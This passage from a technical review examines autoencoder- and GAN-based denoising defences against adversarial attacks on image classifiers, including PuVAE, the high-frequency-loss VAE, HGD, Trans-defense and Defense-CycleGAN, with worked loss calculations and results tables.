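The width of the bottleneck probably explains why the two patch sizes perform so differently. The encoder for 16-by-16 colour patches reduces 768 values to 512, so most of the detail can survive. The encoder for 64-by-64 patches reduces 12,288 values to 1,024, which removes more of a large perturbation but also detail that the classifier needs when the perturbation is small. JPEG shows the same trade-off between its two quality settings.

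At the smallest perturbation, ordinary JPEG compression beat every version of the VAE. At the largest, the best VAE led the stronger JPEG setting by only 1.5 points. The VAE had an advantage in this comparison because its training patches came from the same 1,000 photographs used in the test. Luo and Pfister acknowledge that their method is less effective for small perturbations to large images, the perturbations a person is least likely to notice.

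Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, also trained on clean images but gave the VAE more information. Their encoder and decoder both receive the image's class label along with their usual input, so the network learns what each class looks like. The training loss has three weighted parts:

loss = 0.01 · reconstruction + 0.1 · KL + 10 · classification

The classification part comes from a separate, fixed classifier that classifies the reconstruction. With these weights, the decoder tends to produce a typical image of the class it is given, even when the input shows something else. Hwang and colleagues chose these weights because they gave the best robust accuracy of the combinations they tried.

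The correct label of an incoming image is unknown, so PuVAE reconstructs the image once for each possible label, measures the pixel distance between each reconstruction and the input, and passes the closest reconstruction to the classifier. If a blurred 3 is closest to the "3" reconstruction, for example, the classifier receives a clean, typical 3. The distance comparison largely determines the predicted class, so an attacker who could make the wrong reconstruction the closest would probably fool the whole system.

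Hwang and colleagues tested PuVAE on two classifiers per dataset, with ε = 0.3 for the digit and clothing datasets and 0.06 for CIFAR-10. They call BIM "iterative FGSM".

| Dataset | Defence | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PuVAE | 81.3%, 88.3% | 92.3%, 92.3% | 90.8%, 92.9% |
| MNIST | Defense-GAN | 85.3%, 86.0% | 87.4%, 88.6% | 90.0%, 90.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PuVAE | 59.2%, 52.5% | 72.5%, 71.0% | 80.6%, 79.4% |
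| Fashion-MNIST | Defense-GAN | 56.7%, 58.2% | 65.1%, 66.1% | 68.6%, 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PuVAE | 33.7%, 33.2% | 35.5%, 34.5% | 36.4%, 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defense-GAN | 29.7%, 30.1% | 33.7%, 32.5% | 38.1%, 28.1% |

PuVAE roughly matches Defense-GAN on digits and clearly beats it on clothing under iterative FGSM and CW. It is also about 130 times faster. PuVAE took 0.11 seconds to process 128 digits and Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds, although Hwang and colleagues gave Defense-GAN twice the standard number of restarts.

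These figures cannot be used to rank PuVAE against Defense-VAE, because the set-ups clearly differed. For Defense-GAN under FGSM on clothing, Hwang and colleagues measured 57% and 58%, while the figures that Li and Ji copied range from 62.9% to 89.6%. Within PuVAE's own clothing results, CW was the easiest attack to clean up, although the VAE had trained on no attacks. For Defense-VAE, leaving CW out of training caused the collapse.

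PuVAE, like Defense-GAN, performs poorly on CIFAR-10. The two undefended classifiers labelled 82.1% and 80.3% of clean photographs correctly, but with PuVAE they scored between 31.7% and 36.4% under every attack. Such similar scores across different attacks suggest that the reconstructions lose the object itself, whatever the perturbation. Under CW, one of the two classifiers scored 40.1% with MagNet's plain autoencoder and 56.5% with adversarial training, both higher than with PuVAE.

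## The high-frequency-loss VAE: adding a penalty on lost edges

On colour photographs, the VAE defences lose much of the detail that a classifier needs. He and Singhal (2021), in *Adversarial Defense Through High Frequency Loss Variational Autoencoder Decoder and Bayesian Update*, tried to keep more of it by changing the training loss. Their denoiser, the high-frequency-loss VAE (HFL-VAE), is a VAE with one extra penalty, the spatial frequency loss (SFL), which grows as the edges in the reconstruction depart from those in the original image. Twelve retrained classifiers then vote on each reconstruction.

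He and Singhal added the high-frequency penalty to make edges sharper, although the name could be misread to mean that the network detects and removes high-frequency noise. The penalty does not distinguish fine patterns that belong to the object from those added by an attack.

### Why VAE reconstructions blur

He gives three reasons why a VAE trained with squared error produces blurred images: squared error gives fine detail little weight, the decoder averages over possible images, and the latent vector is random.

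Prominent features, such as the colour of a patch or the direction of a line, account for most of the squared error, while textures and sharp edges add little. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (Bredell, Flouris and colleagues, 2023) later described this using spatial frequency, which is higher for finer patterns. In natural photographs, the power of a pattern (its squared strength) falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a pattern ten times as fine has about a hundredth of the power. Losing the finer pattern completely adds about as much squared error as a 10% error in the coarser pattern's strength. A VAE can therefore reach a low error with blurred images.

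As in Defense-VAE, when several slightly different images share a latent vector, squared error is lowest at their mean, which blurs any edge whose position varies. He adds that photographs contain camera noise, so an averaged output does not follow the exact texture of the input. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) also gives averaging as the likely cause of the blur, but notes that the source is hard to identify.

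The random latent vector makes the averaging worse. The decoder has to produce an acceptable image for every vector the encoder might draw, and some of those vectors could equally have come from a slightly different picture. The decoder therefore keeps its expected error low by outputting a blurred compromise between the possible pictures.

In a later chapter, He also blames compression for the blur. Bredell and colleagues found evidence for this. Some blur remained even with a loss designed specifically against it, and they attributed this to the bottleneck. According to *VIVAT* (2025), a paper on VAE image flaws, the KL term also removes some detail, and a larger weight on the term removes more.

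*Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) distinguishes blurry reconstructions of existing images from blurry new images. Only reconstruction matters for a denoiser, and the paper ties reconstruction quality to the variance that the decoder assumes for pixel errors. He and Singhal use half the squared difference, which corresponds to a variance of 1. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, this assumes a typical error as large as the difference between black and white. A smaller variance would give squared error more weight relative to the KL term.

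### The Laplacian-of-Gaussian filter

Ichimura introduced the spatial frequency loss in *Spatial Frequency Loss for Learning Convolutional Autoencoders* (2018) to sharpen the output of ordinary autoencoders, and did not study attacks. *Authoring image decompositions with generative models* (2016) had already applied a related idea to VAEs. It splits each image into layers of coarser and finer detail and trains a separate VAE on each, so the fine layers get their own squared-error loss.

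Ichimura's loss passes both the original and the reconstruction through an edge filter and compares the results. The filter is the Laplacian of Gaussian (LoG). He and Singhal write it as

LoG(x, y) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − (x² + y²)/2σ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

x and y are distances in pixels from the filter's centre, and σ sets the filter's scale. At each position, the filter multiplies the surrounding pixels by these weights and adds the results. With σ = 1, the weight is −0.318 at the centre, −0.097 one pixel to the side, zero one pixel away diagonally and +0.043 two pixels to the side. The weights sum to almost zero, so the output is close to zero where brightness is uniform. At an edge between dark and bright areas, the output is positive on the dark side and negative on the bright side.

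The larger σ is, the broader the edges the filter picks out. According to its formula, the filter responds most strongly to patterns that repeat about every 4.4σ pixels, which is 3.6 pixels for σ = 0.8 and 14 pixels for σ = 3.2. It responds weakly to much coarser or finer patterns, so Ichimura kept the ordinary pixel loss alongside the filter loss to catch errors the filters would miss.

Ichimura tested the idea on 70 colour photographs with a small autoencoder and three filters. The loss weighted the finest filter at 100 and the others at 10 each. After 2,000 training passes, the filter errors on the same photographs were as follows, in thousandths.

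| Filter scale | Pixel loss alone | Pixel loss and SFL |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.8 (finest) | 18.9 | 7.08 |
| σ = 1.6 | 5.69 | 2.65 |
| σ = 3.2 (coarsest) | 1.37 | 1.34 |

Adding the penalty cut the error at the finest scale by 63% and hardly changed the error at the coarsest. With pixel loss alone, the autoencoder had fitted the coarse patterns early in training, and the remaining gradient was then too small to correct the fine ones. Each pass took about 218 seconds with the penalty, instead of 214. Some colours were still wrong at the end of training with either loss.

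He and Singhal write their loss with a single filter and do not give its σ. This is a serious omission because σ determines what the penalty can detect. By calculation, when σ = 1.6, the filter's response to a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next is less than 1% of its maximum, so the loss would barely penalise such noise. When σ = 0.8, the filter still responds clearly to the same pattern.

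The high-frequency-loss VAE's formula also omits the factor of σ² that Ichimura included to keep different scales comparable. Without it, doubling σ quarters the response to a sharp edge. The terms of the loss have no separate weights, so σ also determines how much the edge penalty counts relative to the other terms.

### The full loss, worked through on one row of pixels

He and Singhal add the edge penalty to the two usual VAE terms. With x̂ for the reconstruction and ∗ for filtering, the loss is

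loss = E[½‖x̂ − x‖²] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)) + ‖LoG ∗ x_grey − LoG ∗ x̂_grey‖

Filtering two images and then subtracting them gives the same result as subtracting first and then filtering. The last term therefore measures how much of the reconstruction error lies at the filter's scale. The term uses greyscale versions of both images, so a colour error that leaves the grey value unchanged does not affect it.

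For example, a clean row of six pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a sharp edge between black and white. A simple one-dimensional stand-in for the LoG filter is [1, −2, 1], which adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel. It gives 0, 1, −1, 0 on the clean row's four interior pixels.

The next table compares three faulty reconstructions of this row. Their summed squared pixel errors are identical.

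| Reconstruction | Pixel values | Squared pixel error | Squared filter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred edge | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Brightness shift | every pixel 0.144 too bright | 0.125 | 0 |
| Leftover noise | pixels alternately 0.144 too bright and too dark | 0.125 | 1.33 |

For the blurred row, the filter gives 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Subtracting the clean outputs leaves errors of 0.25, −0.75, 0.75 and −0.25, whose squares add up to 1.25. A uniform shift cancels out in the filter, so it adds no error. With alternating noise, each pixel's error adds to those of its neighbours, and the filter output is off by four times 0.144 everywhere. He and Singhal's penalty is the square root of the sum of squared errors, which is 1.12 for the blur, 0 for the shift and 1.15 for the noise. Taking the root leaves their order unchanged.

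So the edge penalty is almost the same for missing detail and added noise when the target is the clean row. If the target is the noisy row instead, an output that copies the noise exactly has no pixel or filter error, while the clean row has a pixel error of 0.125 and a filter error of 1.33. Training would then reward the network for copying the noise, and the edge penalty would make that reward much larger.

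Engineers sometimes use separate loss terms to keep edges sharp and to reduce noise. *A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (2026) combines an edge loss with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation is 1 for both the clean row above and the blurred row, but at least 1.87 for the noisy one, so the penalty discourages noise without penalising a sharp edge more than a blurred one. It also needs no clean image for comparison. He and Singhal's loss has no total-variation term.

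Even with the edge penalty, if a latent vector leaves an edge equally likely to be in either of two places, the blurred mean of the two images still gives the lowest loss. But the penalty increases the loss from this uncertainty, which pushes the encoder to record the edge's position more exactly.

### The target is the clean image

He and Singhal almost certainly used clean images as the reconstruction targets. The dissertation by He defines X as the clean training images and computes the penalty between X and its reconstruction. Its separate symbol for attacked images does not appear in the loss. Neither the dissertation nor the paper by He and Singhal describes training on pairs of attacked and clean images, as Li and Ji did for Defense-VAE. The dissertation also contrasts the method with adding noise to a VAE's training inputs.

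On this reading, the training input and the target are the same clean image. Training includes no attacked images, so the loss can't reward copying an attack. It trains the VAE to preserve fine detail in clean images. The noisy row in the example would occur in training only if the VAE produced the noise itself.

The rest of the VAE must then remove the perturbation. He credits the latent distribution, which the KL term pulls towards a mean near zero with a relatively large spread. This is plausible because the decoder trains on random draws around each mean and so learns to produce similar images from nearby latent vectors. A perturbation that moves the latent vector by less than that spread should change the reconstruction only slightly. He does not report how far the attacks move the latent vector.

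Compression contributes less to this defence than to Defense-VAE. The published layer table gives the encoder 1,024 latent means, a third of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas Li and Ji used 128 for digits and clothing. He and Singhal used the same encoder for Fashion-MNIST, whose images have only 784 pixels. The latent code is then larger than the image, so only the KL term and the random draws limit what passes through. However, the table contains mistakes, such as a decoder that would enlarge a 4-by-4 grid to 128 by 128 pixels instead of 32 by 32.

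### Reconstruction quality under attack

He and Singhal trained the VAE with and without the penalty and attacked CIFAR-10 images with FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW at a range of noise levels. They measured the Euclidean (L2) distance between each reconstruction and the clean original. The average distance was lower with the SFL under all four attacks, except for FGSM at ε = 0.15 and above. They plotted the results but gave no numerical values.

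An ε of 0.15 lets each pixel change by up to 38 levels out of 255, nearly five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. He notes that the accuracy of the retrained classifiers also drops from about that ε. One possible explanation is that a VAE trained to preserve fine detail also preserves more of a strong perturbation. This would appear first with FGSM, because it moves almost every pixel by the full ε, whereas BIM and PGD can change some pixels by much less.

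The result shows that the reconstructions came closer to the clean images, but not that their edges became sharper. Euclidean distance measures pixel error, which is the same for all three faulty rows in the example. Filter errors like Ichimura's would have separated changes in sharpness from changes in leftover noise.

The improvement might instead come from a change in the balance between the loss terms. Adding a third term without reweighting the others gives reconstruction more influence relative to the KL term. An ordinary VAE with a smaller KL weight might have improved as well, but He and Singhal do not report that control.

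Bredell and colleagues did tune this weight separately for each loss they compared. They measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, on which higher values mean smaller squared errors, for reconstructions of 64-by-64 face photographs:

| Reconstruction loss | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 22.51 |
| Cross-entropy, a pixel-by-pixel loss | 22.95 |
| Focal frequency loss, which compares frequencies directly | 23.02 |
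| Their own loss against blur | 23.21 |

The best of these corresponds to roughly 15% less squared error than training on squared error itself, so an edge penalty could plausibly lower pixel error too. But the improvement is modest, and cross-entropy, which gives fine detail no special weight, achieved more than half of it. The images were also clean, so the figures don't measure performance on perturbed ones.

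He and Singhal give no classification accuracy for the VAE without the SFL. They report an average lead of about 25 points over rival defences on CIFAR-10, but their system differs from those rivals in its VAE, its classifiers and its use of voting, so the lead can't be credited to the edge penalty. The VAE also still loses detail with the penalty. In a later experiment without voting, He measured 86.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after the HFL-VAE, compared with 94.0% for the undefended classifier. On clean clothing images, the figures were 92.8% and 94.3%.

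### Collective voting

He and Singhal trained 12 classifiers on the reconstructions, four each from the ResNet, Wide-ResNet and DenseNet families. The classifiers differ in depth, width and other settings, and each trained for 50 to 100 passes through the data. For each incoming image, the defence picks a random subset of the 12 and takes a majority vote, breaking ties at random.

The original classifier also labels the reconstruction, and Bayes' rule combines its answer A with the vote's winner B:

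p(c | A, B) ∝ p(A | B, c) · p(B | c) · p(c)

The defence chooses the class c with the highest result. The first two factors come from tables that record how often each combination of answers occurred for each true class in the training set.

Suppose the original classifier predicts "cat" but the vote is "dog". In this example, the tables show that the vote is "dog" for 90% of true dogs, and the original classifier predicts "cat" in 30% of those cases. For true cats, the vote is "dog" only 4% of the time, and the original classifier predicts "cat" in 60% of those cases. If both classes start out equally likely, "dog" scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and "cat" scores 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024. The defence chooses "dog" because its score is about 11 times higher.

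The starting probability p(c) apparently comes from the original classifier's own prediction. This is a poor choice if the attack has already fooled that classifier, and the later Defense-CycleGAN uses equal probabilities for all classes instead. The tables are also likely to be too optimistic, because the 12 networks had trained on reconstructions of the same images used to count their errors. Under attack, both the vote and the original classifier will be wrong more often than the tables imply.

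He and Singhal report that voting adds 3 to 5 percentage points to accuracy. They measure this against the average of the individual networks, so the gain over the best one may be smaller. Their accuracy curves show voting and the Bayesian update only in combination, so the contribution of each is unknown.

He and Singhal then looked at how often the vote corrects a single network's mistake. This recovery rate rises with the number of voters, but each additional network adds less than the one before. The overlap between the networks' mistakes falls as more networks join, because each has a slightly different boundary between classes, and then begins to level off. They plot these results for FGSM on CIFAR-10 and say that the other attacks gave similar results.

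A simple calculation suggests that much of the overlap remains. If five networks were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right 94% of the time, a gain of 14 points. A gain of 3 to 5 points suggests that the networks often fail on the same images. This would be expected because they all receive the same reconstruction. If the VAE has blurred away the object, adding more networks won't recover it.

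Voting is also meant to obstruct an attacker who knows the whole defence. A perturbation computed against one network may work less well on another, and the attacker can't know which networks the defence will draw. A majority vote also has no useful gradient for the attacker to follow. He acknowledges that adversarial images often transfer between networks and recommends making the voters as different as possible. Even so, the defence lost accuracy when He and Singhal computed attacks through the VAE and the retrained classifiers together.

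## Whether adversarial noise is high-frequency, and which losses remove it

The high-frequency-loss VAE is designed to preserve fine detail. Many other defences filter it out, on the assumption that most of an adversarial perturbation lies there. If that were true, blurring an image would remove more of the attack than of the object. Experiments since 2019 support the assumption only for some datasets and classifiers. They also show that a classifier can still mislabel an image after a denoiser has removed most of the perturbation.

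### Coarse and fine patterns

An image is equal to a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Widely spaced stripes (low frequencies) carry smooth shading and broad outlines, and closely spaced ones (high frequencies) carry texture and sharp edges. The Fourier transform and the related discrete cosine transform calculate the strength of each pattern.

A wavelet transform splits an image into coarse and fine parts and records where each detail is. The simplest version replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average and their difference. If an attack changes the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.5), the average stays the same and the difference rises from 0 to 0.2, so the perturbation is purely high-frequency. An attack that produces (0.7, 0.7) instead changes only the average, so it is purely low-frequency. Blurring the two pixels together would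 undo the first change but not the second. On a full image, one round of the transform gives four bands of equal size: a coarse version of the image and three bands of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

### Where the perturbation lies

*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared the wavelet bands of clean and attacked images and concluded that most of the perturbation lies in the three detail bands, but it gives no measurements. Even a measured majority would be weak evidence that the perturbation is high-frequency, because noise spread evenly over all frequencies would also put 75% of its power into those three of the four bands.

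In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD against a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the perturbations were spread roughly evenly across frequencies. Such noise overwhelms a photograph's fine detail, which has little power, but barely changes the coarse shapes, so the high frequencies are more corrupted relative to their original power. Against an adversarially trained classifier, however, the perturbations shifted to low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

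The frequencies that matter most also depend on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies of a PGD perturbation most affect the classifier's output. For normally trained classifiers, these were high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The pattern held for a second classifier design, for resized images and for attacks limited by Euclidean distance. Maiya and colleagues think the high-frequency assumption became common because blurring and JPEG compression had some early success, mostly in tests on CIFAR-10.

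Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the perturbation also depends on which frequencies the classifier has learned to use. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with the high frequencies removed. It labelled 92.0% of clean images correctly, close to the 94.4% for a normally trained classifier. Under PGD with ε = 8/255, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and accuracy fell to 0.05%. An adversarially trained classifier, which also relies mostly on low frequencies, kept 51.7% accuracy under the same attack. Ignoring high frequencies therefore does not explain the robustness that adversarial training gives.

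This is a problem for any defence that only filters, because an attacker who knows about the filter can put the perturbation into the frequencies that pass through it. Yin and colleagues expected such attacks to be easy to find, because random noise at almost any single frequency was enough to mislead their normally trained classifier. Filtering also lowers accuracy on clean images. When Yin and colleagues trained classifiers behind a filter that removes high frequencies, clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 70.8% on ImageNet.

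### Are low-frequency attacks stronger?

Some papers now claim the opposite. *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging* (Najafi, Morsali and colleagues, 2024) states as a general finding that low-frequency perturbations mislead image classifiers more effectively. The experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) support a much narrower version of that claim.

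They attacked ImageNet classifiers with a form of BIM that averages gradients over successive steps, and limited the perturbation to chosen frequencies, in one setting only the lowest 18% of the frequency components. Low-frequency perturbations were more effective than those limited to high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies in every comparison. Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it stronger than the unrestricted attack against defended classifiers, but weaker against a normally trained one. The results did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose small images contain a much narrower range of frequencies.

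An unrestricted attack can also use low frequencies, so with a perfect search it would do at least as well as an attack restricted to them. The restriction must therefore help by making a good perturbation easier to find or more likely to transfer to another network. This fits the results for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, on an adversarially trained classifier, where the restriction helped a one-step attack but not a ten-step attack.

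Low-frequency noise is also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found it visible at ε = 16/255, the limit set by the competition from which they took their defences. Maiya and colleagues, who mostly used 4/255 on ImageNet, describe it as imperceptible.

### Removing most of the noise

If a perturbation can lie at any frequency, a denoiser might try to remove as much of it as possible at every frequency. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested how much removal would be enough. They knew the exact perturbation on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, information no real defence has, so they could delete part of it without damaging the photograph. They then checked whether the classifier ResNet-152, which scored 79% on clean images, recovered.

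Deleting a random half of an FGSM perturbation barely improved accuracy at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. Deleting 80% at 8/255 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%.

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues predicts nearly this result, because keeping a fifth of the changed pixels at 8/255 should do about as much harm as changing every pixel by 1.6/255. In Niu and colleagues' tests, undefended accuracy was 16.4% at 1/255 and 11.0% at 2/255. The original attack was much stronger than necessary, so a fifth of it was still enough to fool the classifier.

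Deleting whole wavelet bands, either only the coarse band or only the detail bands, worked no better. Deleting coarse and fine parts together gave robust accuracy of up to 72%. Deleting 75% of the difference between an autoencoder's latent codes for the clean and attacked images still left accuracy under PGD at only about 48%.

These experiments show that the share of noise removed is a poor measure of a defence. Denoising may still work, because the deletions were mostly random and a trained network can learn which parts of a perturbation do the most harm. Niu and colleagues' own denoiser, which compresses coarse and fine features separately, scored 59.0% under PGD at 4/255 but lowered clean accuracy to 70%. Leaving the detail bands uncompressed lowered robust accuracy by up to 23.5 points, and leaving the coarse band uncompressed lowered it by up to 19.1.

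When the attacker could use the denoiser's gradients, accuracy was 58.7% at the same budget. This figure probably overstates the defence's robustness, because the attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error.

### How leftover noise grows inside the classifier

An earlier experiment shows more directly that pixel error can mislead. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained two denoisers on 210,000 attacked ImageNet images, with the clean originals as targets and the absolute pixel error as the loss. One was an autoencoder with a bottleneck, and the other was a U-Net, whose skip connections carry early features past the bottleneck. The U-Net predicts the perturbation and subtracts it from the input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the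 whole image.

The table compares their pixel error with the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3. The attacker knew only the classifier.

| Denoiser | Pixel error, ε = 4/255 | Accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Pixel error, ε = 16/255 | Accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-Net | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

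At the larger budget, the U-Net removed 62% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. At the smaller budget, the autoencoder's output was twice as far from the clean image as the attacked image was, yet accuracy more than tripled. The autoencoder's bottleneck apparently destroyed the perturbation along with much of the picture. The drawback was lower accuracy on clean images, 58.3% compared with the U-Net's 75.3%.

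To find out why the U-Net failed, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover error through the classifier. With f_l(x) for the output of layer l, they measured

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where x is the clean image and x̂ the reconstruction. On 30 attacked images, the U-Net's reconstructions started with a small error, but the error grew from layer to layer until it was close to that of the undenoised attack. Random noise ended up with a much smaller error at the top. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. The leftover noise is small, but it still has the pattern that the attack chose for its effect on this classifier.

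Their remedy, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), keeps the U-Net and changes the loss:

loss = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

The classifier's weights stay fixed, and its gradient is used to train the denoiser to reduce the pixel errors that change the later layers. One version of HGD compares the last convolutional layer, another compares the raw class scores, and a third replaces the comparison with the standard classification loss, which needs correct labels.

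The next table gives accuracy for all of them. "Own" attacks use Inception v3, alone or with other networks. "Other" attacks use Inception v4, which was not used in training.

| Defence | Clean | Own, 4/255 | Own, 16/255 | Other, 4/255 | Other, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| HGD, last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
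| HGD, class scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| HGD, correct labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

The network design is the same, so the gain of more than 50 points over the pixel-loss U-Net on "own" attacks must come from the loss. The version trained on class scores also protected a different classifier, a ResNet, almost as well as a denoiser trained for that ResNet. A solution based on HGD won the defence track of a 2017 competition with 107 teams.

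HGD's outputs contain more pixel noise than the attacked images do, so it is hardly a denoiser in the everyday sense. Liao and colleagues found that it subtracts a pattern correlated with the perturbation, often subtracts too much, and makes other changes that push the classifier towards the right answer.

What a denoiser removes also depends on the attacks it was trained on. Sharma and colleagues placed HGD in front of an adversarially trained classifier and tested it with low-frequency noise computed against the classifier alone. The attack succeeded as often with HGD as without it. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, a 2018 paper on such attacks, had suggested that denoising in general might fail against them. HGD had been trained on FGSM and iterative attacks with no frequency limit, so its failure resembles that of Defense-VAE when Li and Ji left CW out of its training.

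### What each loss penalises

The two-pixel image shows how the losses differ. The clean image is again (0.6, 0.6). One reconstruction, (0.61, 0.59), contains a faint fine pattern, and another, (0.65, 0.65), is slightly too bright. Suppose the classifier relies on one feature, which is ten times the difference between the two pixels.

| Loss | Fine pattern (0.61, 0.59) | Too bright (0.65, 0.65) |
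|---|---|---|
| Pixel: sum of absolute errors | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Edge: error in the difference | 0.02 | 0 |
| Wavelet: error in the average plus 10 times the error in the difference | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Feature: error in the classifier's feature | 0.20 | 0 |

Pixel loss is lower for the reconstruction with the fine pattern, although only that one disturbs the classifier. The edge, wavelet and feature losses are all lower for the one that is too bright. If the classifier instead relies on ten times the average brightness, the feature loss becomes 0 for the fine pattern and 0.5 for the bright image. The edge and wavelet losses don't change, so they are still lower for the bright image, even though it is now the one that disturbs the classifier.

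An edge loss such as the SFL, or a wavelet loss with extra weight on detail, therefore fixes in advance which frequencies matter. That is risky when the vulnerable frequencies vary with the dataset, the training method and the classifier's design, as *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) also found. The wavelet loss needs the extra weight because, with squared errors and equal weights, a standard orthogonal wavelet loss is identical to squared pixel error. The transform preserves the total squared error.

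A feature loss weights errors by how much they change the classifier's features. It doesn't penalise errors that leave those features unchanged, which is why HGD can return noisier images than it receives.

### Trans-defense: wavelets as input

Trans-defense uses wavelets in the network's input and trains with a pixel loss. The denoiser receives the attacked image and the sum of its three detail bands. It also receives both inputs at two coarser scales, each time with the coarse band as a smaller version of the image. Transformer blocks extract features from both inputs. Cross-attention, which lets one set of features select relevant information from another, then combines them into a reconstruction. Pramanick and colleagues kept the detail bands because classifiers need them for clean images.

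The training loss is the average over all pixels of √((x − x̂)² + c²), where c is a small constant. For errors much larger than c, each pixel's term is close to the absolute error. The loss has no term for the classifier's features, so it does not guard against error amplification.

Pramanick and colleagues then freeze the denoiser and retrain the classifier on denoised attacked images. The table shows ResNet-34's robust accuracy before and after retraining. The test budgets were 0.2 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, all smaller than the training budgets. MI-FGSM, which Sharma and colleagues also used, is the momentum form of BIM.

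| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 90.2% | 89.8% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| MNIST | Retrained | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Original | 77.7% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 79.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Retrained | 89.1% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 71.7% | 74.8% | 68.8% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 84.1% | 83.3% | 84.0% | 83.9% |

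Trans-defense beats the five rival defences in 11 of 12 comparisons when the classifier is retrained. Without retraining, the denoiser scores lower in all 12 than one of those rivals, an earlier feature-guided denoiser. The lead over that rival therefore comes from the retrained classifier, which has learned to classify images despite what the denoiser leaves in them.

Pramanick and colleagues report no version without the wavelet inputs, so it is unknown how much the frequency information contributes. They did test the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare features, and found that going from one to four raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM from 65.7% to 84.1%. They give no accuracy for clean images after denoising and no results for attacks computed through the denoiser.

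## Defense-CycleGAN: two generators that filter and then restore detail

Most of the denoisers described so far use one network both to remove the perturbation and to keep the detail. Defense-CycleGAN, which He and Singhal presented at a conference in 2022, divides these tasks between two generators. In He's dissertation, the first generator filters out noise and the second restores sharp detail.

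The design responds to earlier defences that passed an image through the same VAE several times. Each pass may remove more noise but also adds blur. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. One pass turns the sharp edge 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1. A second pass blurs it further, to 0, 0.06, 0.31, 0.69, 0.94, 1. Repeating the filter can't restore the edge, but a second network with its own weights could learn to sharpen it.

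### The adversarial and cycle losses

The two generators come from CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator turned photographs into maps and the other maps into photographs. Each kind of image had its own discriminator.

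Defense-CycleGAN has generators G_A and G_B, with discriminators D_A and D_B. It uses least-squares losses instead of the logarithms in the original GAN:

discriminator loss = E[(1 − D_A(x))²] + E[D_A(G_A(x))²]

generator loss = E[(1 − D_A(G_A(x)))²]

G_B and D_B have the same two losses. If D_A scores a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.3, the discriminator loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and the generator loss is 0.49. If G_A improves until its image scores 0.6, its loss falls to 0.16 and the discriminator's rises to 0.37. The dissertation's formulas appear to have a root sign over each square, which would turn the terms into absolute values, but He calls the loss least squares.

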